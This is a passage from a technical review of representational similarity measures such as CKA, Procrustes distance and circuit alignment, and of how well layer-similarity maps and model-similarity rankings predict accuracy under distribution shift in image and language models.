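Halving the number of triggering images hardly changes the score, but keeping only a tenth of them cuts it by half. If real networks behave similarly, the block should stay visible through a considerable change in the mix of images and then fade over a fairly narrow range. This would explain why the block remained visible under the smaller shifts in the shift experiment but not under the largest, even if the map is unrelated to the overall distance from the training data.

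In the bottom row, every image triggers the component equally, so all coordinates are the same and centring subtracts them, leaving the component with no variance. A block can therefore vanish either because none of the new images trigger its component or because all of them trigger it equally. These cases look the same in the map, but the activations would be ordinary in size in the first case and very large in the second.

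The explanation also predicts that networks from separate training runs can react differently to the same dataset. If the dataset has many white backgrounds and no blue ones, a network whose dominant images have white backgrounds should keep its block, and one whose dominant images have blue backgrounds should lose it. If distance from the training data mattered instead, both networks should react in about the same way.

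Tissue images could also change the map by activating neurons that photographs don't, if those neurons create a new dominant component in some layers. The map would then change even if the dataset contained the images that triggered the original block pattern.

An experiment that needs no new training could settle most of this. A researcher would take CIFAR-10 networks with known trigger colours and remove from CIFAR-100 every image with a large coordinate on the original first component, which should make the block disappear. The researcher would then add increasing numbers of photographs with the trigger colour to the Patch Camelyon images and, as a control, repeat this with photographs with a colour that doesn't trigger the network, such as green. If the block returned only with the trigger colour, that would strongly support the inference. If it returned with both, a few images that differ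 from the rest would be enough to create a block, whatever their colour. If it returned with neither, the tissue images must be changing the representations in some other way.

### Very large activations in transformers

Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, have a close counterpart to dominant datapoints. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examines has a few dimensions with values 10 to 100 times the median. Researchers have called these "rogue dimensions", "outlier features" and "massive activations". The extreme values occur on only a few tokens, typically the first one, which is often a special marker for the start of the sequence.

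*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. The proof uses the matrix of one layer's activations on one text, with a row for each token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's row, R the sum of the squared lengths of all other rows, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely those rows line up with the first. The sum of squares along the strongest direction is at least M + αR. If a text has 500 tokens and the first row is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this direction accounts for at least 99.95% of the total sum of squares, even if α is 0.

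The predicted pattern appeared in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the middle layers, where the first token's activations were extremely large, the representation collapsed to nearly a single direction. In the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, deleting what the feed-forward part of the first layer adds to the first token prevented the collapse. A measure of how widely the activations spread over different directions stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. This intervention resembles removing dominant images, except that it changes the model instead of the data.

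A block in a similarity map also requires the dominant direction to stay much the same from layer to layer. *OrthoRank* (2025) found this stability in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Once the first token has taken on its special role, its normalised activations barely change through the later layers, while those of other tokens gradually drift. A CKA map that uses all tokens as rows should therefore show a block in these layers.

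*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for an effect on CKA. It studied how to train a small language model to imitate the internal activations of a larger one. Before any such training, it computed linear CKA between every layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and every layer of Qwen3-4B, on tokens sampled from 200 texts. The middle layers had an average similarity of 0.98, and the value hardly depended on which two layers were compared. The two models scored about 24% and 83% on a mathematics benchmark.

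Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of dimensions with the largest average activations from each model, 20 of 2,048 in one and 25 of 2,560 in the other. After the removal, the best-matching layers were closer to the same relative depth, and the similarity between the two models' last layers was only 0.38. They conclude that a few dimensions with very large activations dominate the raw scores. Because they removed dimensions rather than tokens, the result doesn't show which tokens produced the high similarity.

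In this comparison, the middle layers of two different language models look similar, but the blocks of two image classifiers look dissimilar even when only the random seed differs. This is likely because the classifiers respond to different colours, while language models that process the same text share the same first token. Outliers would then lower the similarity between image classifiers and raise it between language models.

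Distribution shift should also affect language models differently, because the trigger is mainly a token's position rather than its content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the first token's activations jump in size at one particular layer and become highly consistent across inputs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues likewise report that this layer is fixed for each model. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, it is layer 5. Every text has a first token, so a change from news to mathematics should leave this kind of block in place. This is again an inference, since none of these experiments compares CKA maps on several kinds of text with and without the first token.

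A change in formatting could have a larger effect than a change in topic. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) ran Gemma models on a short sentence with and without the beginning-of-sequence marker. Without it, massive activations did not appear in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, and they were much smaller in three Gemma-3 models. Two researchers could therefore get different maps from the same text and the same Gemma model if only one of them includes the marker.

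The effect also depends on how the researcher turns a text into a row of the matrix. Liu and colleagues used only the last token of each text, which leaves out the first token's extreme values. Another common method is to average the activations of all tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that with this method, essentially any pair of words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 until the researchers excluded the first token.

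Centring helps linear CKA here because it subtracts whatever is the same in every row. But in an average over T tokens, the first token has weight 1/T, so its contribution varies with the length of the text. If the texts differ in length, the dominant component of the averaged activations could largely reflect length. Replacing short questions of similar length with articles of very different lengths could then change the map even if the model processed both the same way.

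## Does a changed map mean that the model fails on the new data?

A changed map is weak evidence of failure. Researchers compute similarity maps without using the correct answers, so a map can't show directly whether a network's outputs are right. A changed map could still be a warning if maps and accuracy usually changed together. The clearest example of them doing so is from cosmology, where a block appeared in the map of a network that gave poor answers on new data.

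### Two networks from cosmology

*Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) tested convolutional networks that estimate properties of the universe from simulated images. Nobody knows the exact values for the real universe, so cosmologists train such networks on simulations, where they set the values themselves. But different simulation programs produce different images of the same quantities. A network that fails on another program's images may also fail on real observations.

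The images came from two programs, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, and showed either the temperature of gas or the total density of matter. Gondhalekar and colleagues looked at two of the estimated properties: Ωm, the share of the universe's energy that consists of matter, and σ8, a measure of how strongly matter clumps together. They measured accuracy with R², which compares the network's errors with those of a constant guess:

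R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

Perfect estimates score 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and estimates worse than that score below 0. For each test, they also ran 50 images through the network and computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers.

| Images | Trained on | Tested on | R² for Ωm | R² for σ8 | Similarity map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
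| Gas temperature | IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | Layers clearly differ |
| Gas temperature | IllustrisTNG | SIMBA | 0.16 | −10.61 | Block |
| Matter density | SIMBA | SIMBA | 0.99 | 0.98 | Layers clearly differ |
| Matter density | SIMBA | IllustrisTNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | Nearly unchanged, perhaps with traces of a block |

The temperature network failed badly on SIMBA images. Its R² for σ8 was −10.61, which means that its squared errors were 11.6 times as large as those of a constant guess. Its layers also became much more similar to each other. The matter-density network was as accurate on the other program's images as on images from the program it was trained on, and its map hardly changed.

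The researchers supported the visual comparison with two statistics. In the failing case, the distribution of CKA scores moved towards higher values, and the eigenvalues of the map generally became smaller. Because every diagonal entry is 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of layers, so a block produces one large eigenvalue and many small ones. For the matter-density network, both statistics stayed about the same. Gondhalekar and colleagues conclude that robust networks keep modifying their representations from layer to layer on new data, while those of failing networks stagnate.

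### Are stagnant layers a sign of failure?

This conclusion rests on two networks that differ in more than whether they failed. They process different kinds of images and learned from different simulation programs, and the shift was probably larger for the network that failed. Gondhalekar and colleagues suggest that the matter-density network may have performed better partly because its shift appears smaller. A large shift could cause both the block and the errors. The block would then be a sign of unfamiliar images, and would be just as likely to appear if the network's predictions for those images were accurate.

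To separate these explanations, we need a large shift on which a network still performs well, or a small one on which it fails. The simulation dataset contains 13 kinds of images, and networks trained on them are publicly available, so collecting more cases would take little work.

Accurate networks can show a block on familiar data, so a block alone is not a sign of failure. The 164-layer CIFAR-10 network of Nguyen and colleagues had a block on its own test set and classified 94.4% of the images correctly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) presents CKA maps for the Pythia language models on text from the Pile, their training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the layers between the first three and the last also formed a large block.

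Among Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, layers were more similar to each other in larger models, which also predicted text better. Brown and colleagues point out that this would fit the hypothesis that similarity between layers increases as the loss falls. The stagnation reading would suggest the opposite, although model size could also explain the pattern.

Even a block that appears only on the shifted data may not signal failure, because high similarity between layers can simply mean that the new inputs vary in fewer ways. In the network with two coordinates, the two layers looked almost identical when the backgrounds were nearly uniform, but a classifier that reads the shape from layer 2 would work just as well on those images.

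A network can also fail without any change in its map. Adding a constant to a trained network's σ8 output shifts every estimate by that amount but changes no CKA score, because centring removes the constant. Such an error could explain the worst result in the table. If the network's only error were to overestimate σ8 by 3.4 standard deviations of the true values on every SIMBA image, R² would be about −10.6. Gondhalekar and colleagues report only R², which doesn't distinguish a constant error from estimates that are unrelated to the truth.

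They also propose two practical uses for the maps, both of which depend on interpreting blocks as stagnation. One is to remove the layers inside a block as unnecessary. This seems risky for a block that appears only on shifted data. The temperature network was highly accurate on IllustrisTNG images, and its layers produced clearly different representations of them, so it may need those layers to make accurate predictions on such images.

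The other proposal is to add a term to the training objective that makes the map on shifted data resemble the map on familiar data. This would be convenient for real observations because it requires no correct answers. But Davari and colleagues were able to give networks almost any map they chose while barely changing the networks' outputs. Training could therefore make the maps match without improving the estimates.

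### Predicting accuracy from familiar data

Two networks that represent the same inputs differently might also differ in how accurate they are on shifted data. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, using large groups of networks that had similar accuracy on familiar data but different accuracy on shifted data.

They chose the network with the highest accuracy on the shifted data as the reference. For every other network, they measured how dissimilar its representation was to the reference's and how much its accuracy on the shifted data differed. They then computed the rank correlation between these two measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the networks least similar to the reference were also furthest from it in accuracy. They computed the representations only on familiar data, so the test measures how well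 dissimilarity on familiar data predicts differences in accuracy under a shift.

One group consisted of 100 copies of the language model BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and were each fine-tuned separately on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The shifted data came from HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes models relying on shared words. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. On the part of HANS that Ding and colleagues used, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, although the copies performed almost equally well on MNLI.

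Three other tests were harder. Two tested 100 smaller BERT models, made by combining 10 pretraining runs with 10 fine-tuning runs, on sentence pairs involving antonyms or numbers. The third tested 100 ResNets with 14 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights, on 19 kinds of image corruption. The table gives rank correlations averaged over layers and, for the images, also over corruptions. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the representation.

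| Shifted data | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Not computed |

On HANS, all three measures are informative about accuracy under the shift. For CKA, the result depends a lot on the layer. Its correlation peaked at 0.66 in layer 7 and fell to 0.19 in layer 12, the last, where PWCCA still reached 0.57.

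On the harder tests, the relationship almost disappears. Ding and colleagues describe them as a challenge set on which no measure does statistically better than chance. Their layer-by-layer results are slightly more favourable. Most layers show a weak positive correlation in the antonym test, and in the numbers test CKA's correlation is 0.26 in layer 6 and 0.25 in layer 7, with p-values below 0.01. These p-values assume independent models, but models from the same pretraining run are not independent. The two layer results are also the best of 24 combinations of layer and measure, so they are a poor basis for choosing a layer in advance.

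Procrustes distance correlated only weakly with differences in accuracy for each corruption, from 0.17 for shot noise to −0.23 for changes in contrast. A negative correlation means that networks less similar to the best one tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons why HANS was easier. Accuracy varied much more on HANS, so there was more variation to predict. The models in the antonym and numbers tests also differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and it may be harder to account for both at once. The second explanation partly fits the ResNets, which also started from different random weights. Differences unrelated to robustness could therefore make up most of the distance between two networks.

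CKA is also limited by its heavy dependence on the components with the largest variance. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. The CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two training runs only after they had removed 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using this layer to judge the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance crossed the same threshold after 85% of the components were gone, and PWCCA after 55%. If robustness depends on directions with moderate variance, CKA can easily miss a loss of robustness.

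Even the HANS result doesn't give a way to detect failure without labels. The reference is the network with the highest accuracy on the shifted data, and finding it requires labels for that data. Someone with only familiar data could measure which models differ from one another but couldn't tell which would fail.

### Where language models that generalise differ from those that don't

Brown and colleagues studied the same 100 BERT models to find which layers separate the good ones from the bad. They compared the 10 best and the 10 worst on the HANS pairs with overlapping words. Even the best models reached at most about 50% accuracy on this test, which is designed to mislead them. The worst failed almost completely and treated sentences much like unordered collections of words.

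On MNLI text, CKA didn't distinguish the two groups in the early layers. In roughly the last quarter of the network, models from different groups were clearly less similar than models from the same group. CKA therefore detected the difference using only familiar text, on which the two groups scored nearly the same.

The researchers confirmed this with a method called stitching, which tests whether one network can use another's representation. They ran the first layers of one model, passed the activations directly to the remaining layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Switching models in the early layers barely reduced accuracy. Switching in the late layers reduced it substantially if the models came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. This supports the CKA result with evidence about accuracy, which CKA can't provide because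 it only measures geometry.

These layers differ somewhat from those found by Ding and colleagues, whose correlations for CKA were highest in the middle of the network and lowest at the end, perhaps because the two analyses measure different things. A rank correlation can be high even when the differences between models are tiny, as long as they are in the right order, but comparing group averages requires differences large enough to detect. Brown and colleagues also used only the models at the extremes, leaving out the 80 in between, and took each layer's output before the network added it to its running total.

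Both positive results come from the same 100 models, so they are not independent confirmations. These models were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, which probably makes the differences produced by fine-tuning easier to see. Brown and colleagues also knew the HANS scores beforehand and showed that the representations reflect them, which is easier than discovering an unknown weakness. They didn't try to sort the models into groups automatically.

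### Comparing networks on the shifted images themselves

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* makes the comparison on the unfamiliar inputs, using 19 vision models, eight similarity measures and 20 datasets. Seventeen of the datasets contain altered versions of images from ImageNet classes, such as silhouettes, sketches and noisy photographs. The other three introduce new tasks: recognising textures, flower species and the faces of particular people.

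For each dataset, the researchers measured how similar each pair of models' representations were in the layer before the output. They also measured how similarly each pair behaved, for example by checking whether both models misclassified the same images or confused the same classes. Then they correlated the two sets of scores across all pairs.

| Similarity measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
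|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a linear regression predicts one model's activations from the other's. CCA probably scores low partly because of the limitation that Kornblith and colleagues proved. Most of the models have at least 2,048 neurons in this layer, and most of the altered ImageNet datasets have at most 1,280 images, so CCA can hardly distinguish many of these representations.

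The correlations for Procrustes and CKA are much higher than those of Ding and colleagues, but the task is easier because the group of models includes untrained networks with random weights. Procrustes similarity separates pairs of trained networks from pairs with one untrained network very well, with a d′ of 3.73 (the difference between the two group averages, divided by the typical spread within a group). The behavioural measures also separate them, and the weakest has a d′ of 1.68.

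A large part of the reported correlation of 0.70 could reflect the difference between trained and untrained networks, which is little help in choosing between two trained ones. Suppose half of the pairs consist of two trained networks, the other half consist of one trained and one untrained network, and representational and behavioural similarity are unrelated within each half. With the two d′ values above, the correlation over all pairs would still be about 0.57. Recomputing the correlation without the untrained networks would show how much remains.

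For each dataset, the researchers also replaced each model's original classifier with a new linear one, trained on the model's activations for part of the data and tested on the rest. This makes the comparison possible for flowers and faces, which share no labels with the original ImageNet task. But a model whose original classifier fails on silhouettes might do well with a new one trained on silhouettes. The results therefore show whether models with similar representations support similar decisions with new classifiers, but not whether the models would have failed with their original ones.

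Two models can also behave similarly without performing well, because they can make the same mistakes. The reported averages combine all 20 datasets, so they don't show whether the relationship is weaker for new tasks than for altered ImageNet images.

### Can activations reveal rerouted computation?

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing activations is the wrong approach. Two networks can produce nearly identical activations on familiar data through different internal pathways, which may respond differently to a shift. Their Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) compares the pathways instead.

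A circuit here is a small network of the units that matter most for recognising one class. To find it, Banerjee and colleagues insert small trainable modules into a pretrained network. They set one unit at a time to zero and measure how much the score for the correct class changes. They keep the most important units in each layer, then switch those off one by one to see which units in the next layer respond. The result is a graph with units as nodes and their influence on each other as connections.

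They extract a circuit for every class in each training domain, such as photographs or sketches, and compare the graphs between domains. With c classes, this gives a table S in which the entry Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and that for class j in the other. The score is

CAS = (mean of the diagonal entries Sᵢᵢ) − (mean of the other entries Sᵢⱼ)

It is high if a network recognises a dog the same way in photographs and sketches, and recognises dogs and horses differently.

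The main test used 48 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three regularisation settings. The networks were trained on three of the four domains in PACS (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and the fourth served as the shifted data. Banerjee and colleagues ranked the networks by each score and compared the ranking with accuracy on the unseen domain. They repeated this on two larger collections, Office-Home and DomainNet. In the table, SVCCA is CCA after removing directions with little variance.

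| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Accuracy on images from the training domains predicted robustness better than CKA did on all three collections. Anyone with labelled data from those domains can therefore use this simpler measure instead. How well CKA predicted robustness also depended on the unseen domain. Its correlation was 0.81 when that domain was photographs and 0.45 when it was sketches.

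A small example shows that the theoretical argument is sound for familiar data. Suppose all training images show cows on grass or camels on sand. Network A represents the animal's shape with one number, and network B represents the background with one number. Shape and background always go together in these images, so the CKA between the two networks is 1. If new images combine animals and backgrounds at random, only B will fail, but we can't predict this from the original score.

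However, CKA misses the difference because of the choice of probe data, not because it compares activations. On the new images, the two numbers are unrelated and CKA falls to 0. The proof by Banerjee and colleagues has the same limitation, because it assumes that the two pathways produce equal activations only on inputs from the training domains. If their activations in the last hidden layer were also equal on the new images, the same output layer would give the same answers, and their accuracy would not differ. Separately, CKA may still overlook differences in directions with little variance.

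CAS is meant for cases where no new images are available. It switches units off to find which ones the output depends on, which passive comparisons can't show. But like them, it can miss a misleading cue. If each animal appears against the same kind of background in every training domain, network B uses the same background circuit in all of them. Its circuits for cows and camels may also be quite distinct, so it could receive a high score and still fail on a cow in the desert. CAS can expose reliance on a cue only if the cue's role varies between the training domains.

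Banerjee and colleagues describe CAS as a prediction from the network's weights alone, but extracting the circuits requires labelled images and the additional trained modules. They found the circuits reasonably stable. On PACS, circuits extracted from different samples of the same domain differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 between domains. They kept 30 units per layer, which gave the highest correlation on PACS. The other settings they tried gave correlations between 0.71 and 0.87, still above CKA's.

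The evidence against CKA is less clear than the table suggests. According to the main text, Banerjee and colleagues computed the CKA, SVCCA and RSA scores on numerical summaries of the circuits, but according to the appendix, they used activations from the layer before the output. CKA also needs the same inputs in the same order for both sets of representations, but a photograph in PACS has no corresponding sketch, and they don't explain how they matched the images. Their significance tests used only 10 random permutations, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.09.

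These CKA scores also compare one network's responses to different training domains. They don't measure how similar the layers are to each other or how that similarity changes on the unseen domain, so the correlation of 0.58 is little evidence of whether a changed layer map predicts failure. The 48 networks would be well suited to testing that. A researcher could map each one's layers on familiar images and again on the unseen domain, then check whether the networks whose maps changed most also lost the most accuracy.

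## Do models that look alike on one dataset look alike on another?

Most claims about which models resemble each other come from a single dataset. On a different dataset, the similarity scores usually change, but the ranking of model pairs from most to least similar changes much less. The evidence for a stable ranking is good for everyday photographs but weak for specialised images such as medical scans.

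Brown and colleagues found only small changes in ranking on "reasonable datasets" and consider similarity scores a promising tool for models that will encounter unfamiliar data in use. This conclusion depends largely on which datasets count as reasonable. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Brown and colleagues found a significant correlation between how similar models are on familiar data and on out-of-distribution data, but its strength depended heavily on the dataset. Many comparisons can be reversed even when the correlation is statistically significant.

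### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

Ciernik and colleagues later ran a much larger test in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They collected 64 general-purpose vision models, each trained on a dataset at least as large as ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and ran 23 datasets through every model. Some of these datasets contain photographs of many kinds of things, others contain only flowers, pets or aircraft, and a few consist of textures or medical images.

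For each dataset, they took one representation per model, usually from near the output, and computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. The similarity consistency of two datasets is the Pearson correlation between their lists of CKA scores. It is 1 if plotting one list against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the lists have no linear relationship.

The mean consistency over all 253 pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The standard deviation measures how much consistency varies from pair to pair and is not a margin of error. The 253 values are not independent, because they all come from the same set of models and datasets.

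The training objective had the largest effect on how consistent the similarities between models were across datasets. Model size mattered less, and architecture made little difference. Supervised models learn to name the class of a labelled image. Self-supervised models learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match images with captions. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models and least consistent for pairs that combined an image-text model with a supervised one.

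Image-text models were the most similar to each other, whatever their architecture. Self-supervised models were less similar to each other, but their relative similarities were the most consistent across datasets.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model specific categories, and that its features then generalise poorly to images outside those categories. They also offer two less interesting explanations. The layer they used for self-supervised models may be further removed from the training task than the layers used for the others. Self-supervised tasks also vary a great deal, which could raise the correlation just by spreading out the scores. Small changes can reorder pairs that all score between 0.8 and 0.9, but they hardly matter when scores range from 0.2 to 0.9.

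The training objective is also hard to separate from the training data in this collection. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were supervised.

Consistency was also generally higher between datasets of the same type. Three datasets were inconsistent with almost all others: FGVC Aircraft, which contains aircraft photographs, and two medical datasets, Patch Camelyon and a collection of retinal images. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to these datasets' unusual visual structure. A narrow subject alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, since a dataset of pet photographs was among the more consistent ones.

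Model similarities on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were highly consistent with each other, perhaps partly because both datasets have low resolution. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their layer maps, where the block of similar layers remained on CIFAR-100 but not on Patch Camelyon. The two findings are only loosely comparable, because their networks were trained only on CIFAR-10. Even ImageNet-1k showed some inconsistency, mainly with the two CIFAR datasets, so it isn't a neutral standard for comparing vision models.

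### How can the scores change while the order holds?

Ciernik and colleagues conclude that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another", but they also report that the ranking of the pairs is largely consistent. The first conclusion is about the level of the scores, which can change without changing the ranking.

The ranking also changes somewhat, since the mean consistency is well below 1. If the two lists of scores are jointly normal with correlation r, two randomly chosen pairs of models keep their order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

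| Consistency of the two datasets | Comparisons that keep their order |
|---|---|
| 0.63 (one standard deviation below the mean) | 72% |
| 0.76 (the mean) | 77% |
| 0.88 (one standard deviation above the mean) | 84% |

Unrelated lists would give 50%. For a typical pair of datasets, more than a fifth of comparisons would therefore reverse, mostly those between model pairs with close scores. These percentages are approximate because real scores don't exactly follow a normal distribution.

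Similarity varied little between datasets for pairs of models whose average similarity was very high or very low, and it varied most for pairs in the middle. Part of this follows from the scale, since a pair can average close to 1 only if it scores close to 1 on almost every dataset. The pattern is of limited help to someone with a single dataset, because they don't know the pair's average. A pair that scores 0.9 on that dataset may be one of the variable pairs.

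These results agree with those of Brown and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Brown and colleagues studied only a few models and restricted their claim to reasonable datasets, whereas Ciernik and colleagues included datasets as unusual as retinal images. Ciernik and colleagues also found high consistency among datasets with many kinds of natural images. A ranking computed on one such dataset is therefore a fair guide to the ranking on another, but anyone interested in medical images should compute the ranking again on those images.

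Classifier outputs show a similar regularity. Baek and colleagues (2022), cited by Ciernik and colleagues, ranked pairs of ImageNet classifiers by how often their predictions agreed and found that the ranking also held on out-of-distribution data.

There is less evidence on rankings for language models. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they computed linear CKA, averaged over all combinations of layers, on Wikipedia articles, two collections of mathematics problems, and the TruthfulQA question set. On Wikipedia, these averages ranged from 0.106 for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to 0.92 for Microsoft's Phi-4 paired with itself.

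Similarity scores from Wikipedia text agreed relatively poorly with those from GSM8K, one of the mathematics collections. The comparison probably overstates the agreement between datasets, because 23 of the 276 model pairs match a model with itself, and such pairs should score high on any text.

Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models cooperate better. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pair made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pair. Such a result is more convincing if it holds on several sets of text, because a different set could change the pairs' similarity ranking.

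### Does similarity go with similar accuracy?

Ciernik and colleagues tested whether models with similar representations also have similar accuracy. Across pairs of models, they correlated the CKA score with the difference in the two models' classification accuracy on the same dataset. A strong negative correlation means that models with more similar representations tend to be closer in accuracy.

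| Type of dataset | Example | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of natural images | ImageNet-1k | Weak on ImageNet-1k, highly variable on others |
| One kind of natural image | Flowers | Strong |
| Structured images | Textures | Strong |
| Specialised images | Patch Camelyon | Consistently weak |

Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models that were both accurate and dissimilar on ImageNet-1k, but none on the flower images. They suggest that varied photographs contain enough context for several different strategies to succeed. For example, a model could recognise a boat partly by the water around it. Telling similar flowers apart probably depends on a few specific features, so any model that does it well has to represent those features. The result for structured images is less certain because the study included few such datasets.

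The relationship between similarity and accuracy depends on the probe data, just as the similarity scores do. Someone who studied only flowers would conclude that good models have similar representations, but the ImageNet results contradict this.

### Do models agree less on unfamiliar inputs?

A ranking can stay stable even if all the scores fall on unfamiliar data. One can test for such a drop by running the same networks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) does this with a score for individual inputs. An image's score is the cosine similarity between its rows in the two inner-product tables that linear CKA compares. The score is high if both networks place the image in the same position relative to all the others.

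In one study, researchers trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initial weights. Overall similarity in the layer before the output was high, consistent with earlier studies that found CKA scores above 0.9 for such pairs. But on a new measure that scores each image separately, an average of 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85, and the two networks disagreed most often about the class of these images.

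Kolling and colleagues then altered 10% of the test images in various ways. For every type of alteration, the altered images scored lower than the untouched ones. One type was adversarial images, which are changed specifically to mislead a network. Lower agreement on these is unsurprising, because the changes targeted only one of the two networks. The results for the other alterations are better evidence, and they match Kapoor and colleagues' finding that the later layers of two networks are less similar on altered photographs.

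Unfamiliarity can also be a matter of degree. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) measured how agreement between text models depends on word frequency. They used six language models and six embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. Their measure, neighbour overlap, finds the ten words whose representations are most similar to a given word's in each of two models and computes the share that the models have in common.

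They sorted common English words by frequency and computed the overlap within windows of 500 words, moving down the list 250 words at a time. The overlap was higher for frequent words. For pairs of one language model and one embedding model, it fell almost linearly as 1/√f increased, where f is the average word frequency in the window.

Bangachev and colleagues explain this with a statistical argument. They treat a representation as a signal that all models share, plus a bias specific to the model and noise from limited training data. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If a model learns a word's representation by something like averaging over the word's occurrences, the noise should be proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so halving the noise would take four times as many occurrences.

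A straight line in 1/√f also makes sense for neighbour overlap. Noise changes a word's ten neighbours when it moves one word past another at the edge of the neighbourhood. If the noise is small, the number of words close enough to the edge to cross it grows in proportion to the noise.

Tokenizers often split rare words into several pieces, and rare words may be nouns more often than common words are. To test whether these differences explained the trend, Bangachev and colleagues repeated the analysis with only words that every model treats as a single token, and separately with only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. The trend remained in all cases.

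Other explanations are possible. Each window contains different words, and rare words may have fewer obvious neighbours among the other 499, which would make their neighbourhoods less stable even if the noise were the same. The word frequencies also describe English text in general, not each model's training data. The models have at most 4 billion parameters. Even the rarest words in the experiment are ordinary English, so the trend may not hold for text that is truly out of distribution.

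Models can agree almost equally on two sets of similar text by one measure but not by another. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared five language models on two sets of 160 prose passages. The average rank correlation between the models' distance tables (RSA in the narrow sense) was 0.64 on one set and 0.65 on the other, while the match between nearest neighbours was 0.32 and 0.41, respectively. Researchers who report a change in agreement should therefore check it with more than one measure.

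Difficult inputs don't necessarily make models less similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models resembled each other most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This doesn't contradict the results on word frequency, because a problem can be hard to solve even if its wording is familiar. Models with random weights were also more similar to each other than trained models were (CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612). High similarity therefore doesn't prove that models have learned the same thing.

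### A shared space that fails on missing categories

The pointwise score of Kolling and colleagues compares two models at a time, and an image's score depends on the other images in the set. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, developed a score for whole groups of models that doesn't depend on the other test images. It works in four steps:

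1. Average the representations of all models on a set of fitting images to create a template, adding zeros where a model has fewer neurons than the largest one.
2. Rotate or reflect each model's representation to match the template as closely as possible, as in the Procrustes distance.
3. Average the rotated representations to make a new template, and repeat the second step until the template hardly changes.
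4. Apply each model's final rotation to its representation of a new image, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of models.

Saha and colleagues used 45,000 ImageNet images to fit rotations that align 21 supervised vision models in a shared space, then tested the rotations on 5,000 other images. For every model, the nearest point in another model's representation belonged to the same image at least 64% of the time on average, compared with 0.02% by chance. An image scores high if all models place it in about the same direction in the shared space. Typical examples of a class scored higher than cluttered or ambiguous images.

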